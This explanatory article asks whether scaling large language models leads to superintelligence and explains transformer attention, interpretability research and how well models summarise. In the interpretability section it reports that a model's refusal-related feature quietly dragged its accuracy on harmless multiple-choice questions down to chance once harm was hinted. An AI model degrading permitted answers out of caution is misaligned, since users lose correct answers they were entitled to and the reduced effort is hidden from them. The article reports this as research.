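# Large language models as a route to superintelligence: how they interpret language, and whether scale alone is enough

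## What are large language models, and what would count as superintelligence?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a probability to every word that could come next. It can write letters or software by repeatedly picking one of these words, adding it to the passage, and predicting again. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all work this way. Since about 2019, their developers have built ever larger versions and trained them on ever more text. The results have been good enough that some researchers expect the same method to lead to superintelligence, a machine far more capable than people at nearly every kind of thinking. Others expect the method to stop improving well before that, or think it was never a route to superintelligence.

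In 2023, chatbots wrote smoothly but made mistakes in arithmetic. The strongest models of late 2026 can do much more. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that, in tests before release, the company's newest model settled two open questions about black holes, designed three working electronic devices and, in 30 hours, put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by Google DeepMind researchers, reports that AI systems have moved Bun, a software project of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. It also reports that AI systems have found nearly a thousand security holes in the core of the Linux operating system, confirmed them and drafted the repairs.

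### From hand-written rules to word prediction

The field that produced these models, natural language processing, tries to get computers to do useful things with human language. Its central idea, predicting text, was already in use around 1950, when Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess a text letter by letter to measure how predictable English is. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) recounts how the field soon turned away from prediction. Noam Chomsky argued against statistical models of language, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert argued against neural networks, and from about 1965 to the early 1990s most researchers worked with explicit symbols and rules of grammar. Fred Jelinek's speech recognition group at IBM was an exception. Between 1975 and 1985 it built systems that counted how often words follow one another, and it coined the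 term "language model". In the 2000s researchers began to replace the counts with neural networks, which are webs of simple computing units that a training program adjusts from examples. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's large models, appeared in 2017 as a tool for machine translation. Prompting followed in 2019. Before then, anyone who wanted a program to sort film reviews into good and bad had to label many reviews and train a program for that one job. With prompting, they could type the request and have a text predictor fill in the answer.

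### How developers build one

A language model reads and writes tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of one. In English most tokens are whole words, because English dominates the training text, but text in other languages splits into smaller pieces. For example, the 12 German words in the title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy become 27 tokens. "Large" refers mainly to the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, most of which are called weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Some models now have trillions of parameters.

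Pretraining, the first stage, is an automated version of Shannon's guessing game. The training program gives the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The program then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. It moves forward one token, continuing from the real text rather than the model's guess, and repeats the process an enormous number of times. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct next token is already in the text.

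Predicting text well requires some information about the things it describes. To finish "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by", it helps to have some record that these are flowers. Completing "The square root of 4 is" takes a little arithmetic, and completing a sentence about the author of *A Room of One's Own* may require knowing that Virginia Woolf wrote it. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains why this interested people who wanted artificial intelligence and not just better autocomplete. Text on the internet is a product of human thinking, from political arguments to mathematics, so a model that predicts this text better is also a better model of the outputs of thought. This argument does not establish whether the model also acquires anything like the thinking that produced them.

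A model that has only been pretrained may continue a prompt instead of answering it. When researchers asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it replied with a request to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old, which is a plausible continuation but useless as an answer. Developers fix this in post-training, which is all the training after pretraining. In instruction tuning, the model still predicts tokens, but the data are instructions paired with good responses, and only its predictions of the response count. Developers then train the model on preferences. People or another model choose the better of two responses, and training makes the chosen kind more probable and the rejected kind less so.

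The last stage in Jurafsky and Martin's account is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts a mathematics problem, a program checks the result, and training makes the correct attempts more probable. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what a person wrote next. At this stage it only has to reach a correct answer, so it can in principle use a method that no one has written down. The training is limited by what a program can check. A sum is easy to verify. A program can also verify that an essay runs to more than 30 sentences and includes the words "waste", "material" and "meal", and developers do train on constraints of this sort, but such checks do not measure whether the essay is any good.

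Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer once training has fixed its weights. Each token takes another pass through the network, so a model that writes out intermediate steps before answering applies more computation to the problem. Users once had to elicit this "chain of thought" by including worked examples in the prompt, but reinforcement learning has since made it the default. Developers also turn models into agents by letting them output actions, such as running a search or using a calculator. Ordinary software carries out each action and pastes the result into the text, and the model continues predicting tokens from there.

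### What "loss" measures

Developers track pretraining with a number called loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the correct next token.

Jurafsky and Martin use the phrase "So long and thanks for" as their running example. Their imaginary model has a vocabulary of only four words, and it gives the next word "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If the text continues with "all", the loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of 0.44, or about 0.82. If it continues with "that", the loss is about 2.53. A model that gave the right word a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. The loss grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so confident mistakes produce very large losses.

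The loss for a whole text is the average over its positions:

loss = −(1/T) × [ln p(word 1) + ln p(word 2) + … + ln p(word T)]

where T is the number of words predicted and each p is the probability of the correct word given everything before it. Let the phrase run on to "all the fish". The textbook's model gives "the" a probability of 0.77 once "all" is in place; say it gives "fish" 0.10.

| Correct next word | Probability the model gave it | Loss at that word |
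|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| the | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| fish | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| Average | | 1.13 |

Perplexity expresses the loss on another scale, as e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 1.13 gives a perplexity of about 3.1, which means that the model was on average as unsure as if it were choosing evenly among about three words. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, treats loss and perplexity as interchangeable, and predicting text as equivalent to compressing it. The link between prediction and compression comes from Shannon. An ideal code uses few bits for a likely word and many for an unlikely one (1.2 bits for "all" in the example and 3.3 for "fish"), so a better predictor produces a smaller file.

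Losses for different models are comparable only if the models predicted the same text, and a per-token average also depends on how finely each model divides that text into tokens. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes perplexity as a common measure for AI developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, interprets this as the log-perplexity of the base model (the model before post-training), which is essentially its pretraining loss. This measure excludes whatever reinforcement learning or a long chain of thought adds later.

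### Where to put the bar

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks, but the standard depends on which people are used for comparison. Genewein and colleagues require the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. That standard is low enough that their first AGI would already be superhuman at many things, since current models are.

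The best-known definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* reserves the word for a mind that far outperforms people "in virtually all domains of interest". This rules out AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players but could do nothing else. The definition leaves open how many humans the machine must outperform. A natural reading is that it must outperform any individual, however gifted.

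Genewein and colleagues define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually everything people do. The groups they have in mind are roughly tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about the size of a whole research field or a large corporation, working on a single problem for ten years. The system should also be faster, perhaps by a factor of ten. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could spend the decade building a superintelligence and have it solve the problem.

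Genewein and colleagues set a considerably higher bar than Bostrom. A system somewhat better than the best living specialist in every subject would arguably meet Bostrom's definition, yet it might still lose to the combined efforts of the world's cancer researchers. Genewein and colleagues would place a system at expert level in every subject between AGI and ASI. But they allow a single ASI to consist of millions of copies running in parallel, and software is easy to copy. A model that falls short of their bar on its own might therefore meet it as many copies working together, if the copies could be organised well, which is a separate problem.

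They also consider, but set aside, an even stricter test, under which a system counts as superintelligent when adding a large group of humans to it makes practically no difference to its performance.

None of these lines is sharp, and Genewein and colleagues do not think they need to be. Their definitions are based on a theoretical measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two of the co-authors, proposed in 2007. The measure scores a system on every task that a computer could in principle pose, then averages the scores with more weight on the simpler tasks. Nobody can calculate the result, even in principle, but the measure presents intelligence as a continuum on which AGI and ASI are two regions far apart. Real systems will not improve evenly across subjects, and a model may be far better than experts in one subject while it is worse than an ordinary person in another.

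### Three claims that go by the name of "scaling"

People can mean different things when they say that scaling will lead to superintelligence, and much of the argument is between people who have not settled which meaning they are discussing.

The boldest version of the claim that large language models can lead to superintelligence is that scale alone is enough. On this view, developers could keep the transformer and the objective of next-token prediction, and only add parameters, text and computation. The main evidence for this view is scaling laws, the formulas that relate these quantities to loss.

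A more moderate version holds that current methods are enough if developers scale all of them, including reinforcement learning and test-time compute. This combination is close to what Genewein and colleagues mean by the current paradigm. They see some theoretical reason to think it could reach superintelligence without a fundamental barrier, but they describe the reasons as neither complete nor conclusive. Even their theory, which gives prediction a very large role, adds explicit planning on top of the predictor, so it lends little support to the claim that scale alone is enough.

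Another view is that a language model will be one component of a superintelligent system whose other parts will require new ideas. Candidates for those parts include continual learning (going on learning after training ends), handling very long texts and robust planning, which Genewein and colleagues name as clear weaknesses of today's models. Some critics reject even this role for language models because they think text is the wrong foundation.

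The same evidence can bear on these claims very differently. If a model proves a hard theorem after heavy reinforcement learning on checkable proofs, that supports the claim about the whole recipe but is almost no evidence about scale alone, which excludes such reinforcement learning. Pachocki's remark that most other methods are "harnessing" the intelligence of a trained predictor is compatible with all three claims, because it concerns where the intelligence comes from, and a predictor could supply all of a system's intelligence without being the whole system.

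The line between the whole recipe and further ideas is also not sharp. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was a new idea not long ago and is now a standard stage of training. Genewein and colleagues count current research on continual learning as part of the present paradigm, while a sceptic would call it the further idea that the recipe lacks. If that research succeeds, they could both claim to have been right.

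## How does a transformer use context to interpret language?

Any program that predicts text must handle words with several meanings. After "she walked down to the bank to", the next words might be "deposit a cheque" or "look for frogs", and which is more likely depends on the earlier text. A transformer gives each word a representation that changes with the words before it. The same mechanism lets it connect a pronoun to a noun or pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt.

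### One vector per word

The best-known earlier method, word2vec, gave each word a single representation in the form of a vector, or list of numbers. A group at Google released it in 2013. One version of the program learns the vectors by guessing a missing word from its neighbours, and another, called skip-gram, by guessing the neighbours from the word. Words that appear near similar words end up with similar vectors. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) reported that the method could learn good vectors from 1.6 billion words in less than a day. Simple arithmetic on the vectors also turned out to be meaningful. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen".

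But word2vec gives "bank" the same vector in every sentence, a compromise between the riverside and the financial institution. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) describes two related weaknesses. The vectors don't account for word order, and combining those for "Air" and "Canada" doesn't give the meaning of "Air Canada". The paper addresses the second weakness by finding common phrases and giving each its own vector. This works for names like "Air Canada", but no list of phrases can cover every possible sentence.

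Recurrent neural networks took the sentence into account by reading one word at a time and updating a running summary, so anything in the first word of a 50-word sentence had to survive 49 updates to affect the last. They were also slow to train, because each update had to wait for the one before. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) dropped the running summary. In their transformer, every word can draw information from every other word in one step, and the computer can process all the positions in a training text at the same time. Their larger model set a new record for English-to-German translation after three and a half days of training on eight graphics processors. Without parallel processing, the enormous training runs of the following years would have been much harder.

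### What happens to a token

The network first looks up a vector for each token. In Vaswani and colleagues' base model, this vector has 512 numbers. At this point "bank" has the same vector in every sentence, as in word2vec.

The network then adds information about position. Attention works by adding things up, and a sum comes out the same in any order, so without this step "dog bites man" would be hard to tell from "man bites dog". Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of waves to the token vectors:

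PE(pos, 2i) = sin(pos / 10000^(2i/512))

PE(pos, 2i+1) = cos(pos / 10000^(2i/512))

Here pos is the token's position and i picks out a pair of the 512 numbers. The shortest wave repeats about every 6 tokens and the longest about every 63,000, so the short waves distinguish neighbouring tokens and the long ones distinguish distant parts of a text. "Attention Is All You Need" uses waves because a shift of a fixed number of places is then always the same linear operation, in the hope that this would make relative positions easy to learn. Position vectors learned from data worked almost equally well. Many later models instead rotate some of the vectors by an angle that depends on position.

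Next comes attention itself. The network multiplies each token's vector by three matrices of learned weights, which produces three shorter vectors called the query, the key and the value. The query of one token and the key of another determine how much the first draws on the second. The value is the information that actually moves. The whole operation fits in one line:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

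Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, stacked as rows. QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of tokens, calculated by multiplying one token's query by the other's key, number by number, and adding up the results. For each token, softmax raises e to the power of each of its scores and divides by the total, which gives positive weights that sum to 1. Multiplying these weights by V gives each token a weighted average of the values.

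Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in each query and key vector, keeps the scores from getting too large. If the entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, a score has variance d. With d = 64, as in the original model, the scores have a standard deviation of 8, and a gap of 8 between two scores makes one token's weight about 3,000 times the other's. Softmax then tends to put nearly all the weight on one token, and small changes to the scores have almost no effect, so training barely changes the result. Dividing by √64 = 8 reduces the gap to 1 and the ratio to about 2.7.

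This example uses the sentence "she sat on the river bank" and assumes that each vector has only two numbers. In a value vector, the first number stands for "land and water" and the second for "money". The query for "bank" is (2, 2). All the numbers are invented, and the weights are rounded.

| Token | Key | Score with "bank" | Score / √2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| she | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.021 | (0, 0) |
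| sat | (0.5, 0) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.042 | (0, 0) |
| on | (0, 0.5) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.042 | (0, 0) |
| the | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.021 | (0, 0) |
| river | (1.5, 1) | 5 | 3.54 | 0.704 | (2, 0) |
| bank | (1, 0.5) | 3 | 2.12 | 0.171 | (1, 1) |

The score for "river" is 2 × 1.5 + 2 × 1 = 5. The weighted average of the values is 0.704 × (2, 0) + 0.171 × (1, 1), or about (1.58, 0.17). The network adds this to the existing vector for "bank". If that vector was (1, 1), equally riverside and financial, the new one is (2.58, 1.17), which leans heavily towards the riverside meaning. If "savings" replaces "river", with the same key but the value (0, 2), the result is (1.17, 2.58), which leans towards the financial meaning.

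In a real network, the individual numbers rarely have such clear meanings, and another matrix multiplies the result before the addition. The vector for "bank" still ends up depending on the rest of the sentence.

A single weighted average would blur together different kinds of information, such as which adjective describes a noun and which verb that noun belongs to. So each layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. The original transformer had 8 heads with vectors of length 64, which took about as much computation as a single head with vectors of length 512.

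After attention has moved information between tokens, a feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately. It expands the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero, and compresses the result back to 512. In each encoder layer of the original transformer, the feed-forward network holds about two-thirds of the weights, roughly 2.1 million compared with 1 million for attention.

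The original transformer stacked six such layers in each of its two halves. The first half processed the source sentence and the second generated the translation. Most language models since then have kept only the generating half and made it much deeper. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 126 layers. Each token has a vector that passes through all the layers, which researchers call the residual stream. At the first layer, it encodes little more than which token is present, as *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) explains, and each layer adds to it. After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

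A model trained to predict the next token must not have access to that token in advance, so during training a mask sets the scores for all later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. In "the bank of the river", the vector for "bank" therefore cannot contain information from "river". Tokens after "river" can draw on both words, so the model can resolve the meaning of "bank" there.

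### Pronouns, repetition and examples in the prompt

Choosing between two senses of "bank" is fairly easy, because a nearby word like "river" shows which one is meant. Pronouns can be harder. In "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too big", "it" refers to the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", "it" refers to the suitcase. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed pairs like this as a test of machine intelligence, since grammar gives no clue to the answer. A translator into French has to work out which noun "it" refers to, because "trophée" is masculine and "valise" is feminine.

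Attention can combine information from "trophy", "suitcase", "fit" and "big" at one position, but the model also needs some record that things don't fit when they are too large for the container. That record has to come from training and is stored in the weights, while the context supplies the particular trophy and suitcase. Whether this combination counts as understanding is a separate dispute.

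Context also lets a model use patterns that were never in its training text. Suppose a story introduces a character with the invented name "Vellory Quist". The next time "Vellory" appears, a good model gives "Quist" a high probability of coming next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) attributes this to attention heads called induction heads. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "Quist" also contains the information that "Vellory" came before. When "Vellory" appears again, an induction head in the following layer matches it to that information and raises the probability of "Quist". The rule "if A was followed by B earlier, expect B after A" works for any A and B.

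Olsson and colleagues argued that the induction heads that copy names also account for much of the broader ability called in-context learning. They conceded that their definition was loose, because they had named the heads after a cluster of behaviours that tended to occur together. Later evidence is more direct. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers switched off all the induction heads in three small models while the models predicted artificial sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then did no better than chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads, chosen at random, made little or no difference. So the two smaller models needed induction heads for this task, while the largest evidently had some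 other way of doing part of it.

In-context learning is when a model picks up a fact or a task from the prompt without any change to its weights. A model given "plum → purple, lemon → yellow, lime →" will answer "green" without being told that the task is to name colours. OpenAI's GPT-3 made this ability famous in 2020. It surprised many researchers because the model had been trained only to predict text, not to learn from examples.

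One possible explanation for why predicting text teaches a transformer to learn from context is that rare words come in bursts. A surname that appears once in a million pages may appear 40 times in one biography. A model that remembers only what is common in general will predict that biography badly, so training favors using what has just appeared. Stephanie Chan and colleagues at DeepMind tested this idea in 2022 with image sequences. Transformers learned from context when items in the training data came in bursts and many categories were rare. Otherwise, they tended to store the answers in their weights.

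A second explanation is that in-context learning involves inferring what sort of document the prompt is. Sang Michael Xie and colleagues at Stanford proposed in 2021 that a model trained on recipes, court rulings and quizzes has to infer which kind it is reading to predict the next word. Examples in a prompt would then help the model find a task it had already learned in training. Sewon Min and colleagues found support for this in 2022, when replacing the correct answers in the examples with random ones often barely reduced performance. But Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google showed in 2023 that large models can follow examples with reversed labels, in which every favourable review is marked negative, while small models mostly keep using the normal labels. Finding a familiar task doesn't easily explain this, so larger models seem to learn more from the prompt itself.

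There is also a mathematical argument that attention can carry out a learning algorithm. Suppose the examples are pairs of numbers (xᵢ, yᵢ) and the task is to find a w such that y = wx. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, starts from a guess such as w = 0 and moves it in the direction that reduces the squared error. After one step of size η, the prediction for a new input x is

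η × Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

This is attention without the softmax, with x as the query, each xᵢ as a key and each yᵢ as a value. With the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 and a step size of 0.2, the prediction for 3 is 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6, which is right. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues found in 2022 that small transformers trained on such problems learned weights that do something very close to this. It is much less certain whether large language models do the same with ordinary text.

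These explanations are compatible. The first gives a reason for a network's behavior, and the third could describe how the network produces it. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer. They found that only three directions in the space of possible weights account for the appearance of an induction head, and that the training time before it appears grows with the square of the context length.

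Training models only to predict the next token produced a general ability to learn from examples in the prompt, which their designers had not built in. This gives some support to those who expect scale to produce further abilities in the same way. But the model retains nothing from the examples once they are no longer in the prompt.

### What researchers find inside trained models

A person can know the formula for attention without knowing what a trained model has learned to do with it. The model's weights are billions of numbers that no person chose. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers do.

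*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, is the most detailed recent attempt to explain how a transformer uses context. A single unit in a network often responds to several seemingly unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward parts, made of 30 million "features", units that each tend to respond to one recognisable concept. For a given prompt, they could then graph which features activated which others on the way to the answer.

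One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completed with "Austin". It might have memorised the connection between Dallas and Austin, or it might have first identified the state as Texas and then found its capital. In the graph, features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", while features for "capital" activated others that promote the names of capitals. Together these led to "Austin". There was also a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

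A graph of a substitute model is only a hypothesis about the original, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening in the original. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features that promote capitals made it complete the sentence with something other than a capital. They then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to identify the features that represented California. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the state was an intermediate step, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not give the capital of California.

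Researchers found signs of planning in a language model. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". So a model that outputs one token at a time may already have possible endings for a line before it starts writing it. The researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, and could not tell whether the model hadn't planned the others or their tools had missed the planning.

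These results have major limitations. The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and the published examples come from those successes. Even in these cases, the graphs capture a small fraction of what the model does. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can show what happened after information about Dallas reached the last word, but not why the attention heads brought it there.

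Later work has filled in some of that gap. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave the same model 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it got all of them right. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. They traced the drop to attention. A refusal-related feature on the query side combined with harm features on the key side to lower the score for the correct option, so the heads that usually retrieve the answer failed to do so. Counteracting that one refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%. The query can be read here as carrying something like "refuse" and the key something like "harmful", and their product in the attention formula is negative.

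*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to translate a model's internal activity directly into English using three copies of the model. The first copy supplies an activation, which is the vector at one token and one layer. The second turns the vector into a short text, and the third tries to reconstruct the vector from that text alone. Training rewards texts that allow a good reconstruction, on the theory that such a text must contain the information in the vector. The reconstruction score is 0 for always guessing the average vector and 1 for a perfect match, and the systems reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

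Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested the carrot couplet on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and the text describing the model's activity at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers then edited the text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted both versions back into vectors and added the difference to the model's activity at the line break. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme accordingly, for example to "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The failures show how rough the translation is. The training also doesn't require the texts to be true, and one explanation of the carrot couplet included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in it. The paper sensibly advises reading the texts for recurring themes and checking them by other methods, but invented details about a model's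 reasoning are much harder to catch than an invented phrase, which can be checked against the couplet.

Another tool from 2026, the Jacobian lens, produces a list of single words instead of sentences. For each layer, it estimates how changing the activity there would affect, on average, each word's chance of appearing now or later. The model is most ready to use the words at the top of the list. When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the list included "halfway" and "done", neither of which was in the prompt or the answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the lens, also reports that when researchers suppress the part of the activity the lens identifies, the model still writes fluently and makes simple inferences automatically but struggles with more complex reasoning. This suggests that fluent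 prose and multi-step reasoning depend on partly different internal processes. The lens covers only words that are a single token long and gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

None of this fully explains how any large model works, and some of the leading groups no longer make a full explanation their main aim. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to more immediate problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar move at Anthropic, whose interpretability team had until then aimed mainly to understand fully how neural networks work. The team now concentrates on safety work that can be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because this work has become more urgent as newer models do more of their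 reasoning without writing it down.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), at the company Goodfire, are more hopeful. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, they argue that a network's own units, its neurons, are easier to interpret than most people in the field have believed, and that there is less need for substitutes for them. On each pass through Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a Chinese open-weight model, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one main role. Given a short description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. These results are encouraging, but they don't explain how millions of neurons combine to produce a proof or a summary.

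### What long texts cost

Because attention connects all tokens directly, the number of scores grows with the square of the length of the text, so a text twice as long needs four times as many. This hardly mattered in 2017, when the inputs were sentences. Vaswani and colleagues noted that attention needed less computation than a recurrent layer as long as the text had fewer tokens than each vector had numbers. Their vectors had 512 numbers, so a sentence of 40 tokens was well within this limit. Each head in each layer computes about half a million scores for a text of 1,000 tokens, and about 500 billion for a text of a million tokens.

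"Attention Is All You Need" already suggested reducing the computation needed for long texts by letting each token draw only on a neighbourhood of fixed size. Computation then grows in proportion to the length of the text, but information from far away has to travel through several layers, which gives up part of attention's advantage of linking distant tokens directly. As a compromise, some later models alternate between layers with local attention and layers with full attention.

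Memory is another constraint. To avoid recomputing everything for each new token, the system stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B, this takes about half a megabyte per token at the usual precision, or about 66 gigabytes for a single conversation that fills its window of 128,000 tokens.

Context windows have grown enormously. In 2020, GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens, or a few pages. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro offered a million in 2024, as did OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025. Meta advertised 10 million for its Llama 4 Scout that year. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words of English, enough for several long novels, but fewer words in languages that split into more tokens. Text outside the window has no effect on the model's answer unless other software retrieves it or the window includes an earlier summary of it.

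A model may use a long text poorly even if the text fits in its context window. One reason is that the softmax makes the attention weights sum to 1, so every token in the text takes a share. Suppose the one relevant token scores 5 points higher than all the others, which score the same. Among 100 others, it gets about 60% of the weight. Among a million, it gets about 0.015%, and its value contributes almost nothing to the average. It would need a lead of nearly 14 points to keep half the weight. A network can learn to produce such leads, and its many heads and layers give it many chances to do so, but it has to single out the right token much more sharply than in a short text.

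## How well do language models summarise and converse?

Most people rely on a model's ability to interpret context when they ask it for a summary or talk to it. To summarise a report, the model has to pick out what matters and restate it without changing the meaning. In a conversation, the text to interpret grows with every message, and a later message can change the meaning of an earlier one. Current models do both well enough for everyday use, but many overstate scientific findings when they summarise them, and models do much worse on a task when the instructions are spread over several messages.

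### Scoring summaries by shared words

An extractive summary copies sentences or phrases from the source, while an abstractive summary restates the content in new words. Early summarising programs were mostly extractive, because choosing sentences is much easier than writing them. Copying also makes it hard to invent facts, though a copied sentence can mislead if the summary omits a qualification that followed it. An abstractive summary can combine points from different pages, but each rewording may alter the meaning.

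For most of the past two decades, researchers scored summaries with ROUGE, a family of measures that Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004. ROUGE counts the words that a summary shares with a reference summary, usually one by a person. The variant called ROUGE-L finds the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. In its simplest form, the score is

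ROUGE-L = 2 × LCS / (words in the summary + words in the reference)

Suppose the reference is "The council rejected the plan to close the library". The summary "The council approved the plan to close the library" means the opposite, but it shares eight of its nine words with the reference and scores 2 × 8 / 18 = 0.89 for word overlap. "Councillors voted to keep the library open" is correct but shares only three words with the reference, so it scores 2 × 3 / 16 = 0.38.

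ROUGE also depends on good reference summaries, which the two standard collections lacked. One used the bullet-point highlights from CNN and Daily Mail articles, and the other, XSUM, used the bold opening of BBC articles. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) asked people to rate these references. The raters scored them below most of the automatic summaries and considered only 37% of the XSUM references faithful to the article. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, ROUGE-L still ranked systems for relevance much as human raters did (a rank correlation of 0.72). On XSUM, its correlation with faithfulness was −0.27, so higher-scoring systems tended to be slightly less faithful.

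### A small tuned model beats a large untuned one

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know why some language models summarised so much better than others. They compared ten models on 100 articles from each collection, with three people rating every summary. Faithfulness was a yes-or-no judgement, and coherence and relevance went from 1 to 5. These are some of the results for the CNN and Daily Mail articles:

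| Source of the summary | Examples in the prompt | Faithfulness | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 0 | 0.76 | 2.65 | 3.50 |
| Instruction-tuned GPT-3, 350 million | 0 | 0.88 | 4.02 | 4.26 |
| Instruction-tuned GPT-3, 175 billion | 0 | 0.99 | 4.15 | 4.60 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 5 | 0.99 | 3.95 | 4.34 |
| Existing references | n/a | 0.84 | 3.20 | 3.94 |

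With no examples in the prompt, the small instruction-tuned model did better than an untuned model 500 times its size. The large model often failed to do what the prompt asked. For instance, after summarising an article about a £140,000 handbag, it added the question "What is the main idea of the article?", which would be a likely continuation if the text were a school exercise.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning, not size, was the key to summarising on request. That conclusion needs a slight qualification, because five examples in the prompt brought the large untuned model close to the tuned one (fourth row). Pretraining had therefore already given it most of the ability, and tuning made that ability available without examples. Size mattered too, since the larger tuned model's summaries were more faithful than the smaller one's.

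They also paid freelance writers for better summaries and compared them with the best model's. Raters judged the two about equal overall, although individual raters consistently preferred one or the other. The model copied much more of the article than the writers, who paraphrased.

### Checking one claim at a time

Researchers now usually judge faithfulness by breaking a summary into small claims. "The council met on Tuesday and rejected the plan by seven votes to two" contains a day, a decision and a count, any of which could be wrong. A person or another model checks each claim, and the score is the share that the evidence supports.

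How human summaries compare with those of language models depends on what counts as evidence. A writer summarising a physics paper for the public may correctly explain what a neutrino is, even if the paper doesn't. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) found that human summaries in a set of science news scored below the average of five models when only the source counted as evidence, but recovered when checkers could also consult outside knowledge. People more often added background on purpose, while the models more often made things up.

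Liu and colleagues tested how well GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models summarise five kinds of material, including European legislation in 24 languages. Raters who did not know where the summaries came from ranked the human summary above the model's 66% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher out of 5 on informativeness and faithfulness, but GPT and Claude scored slightly higher on coherence. The models also followed the order of the source more closely than the human writers did, and compressed it less.

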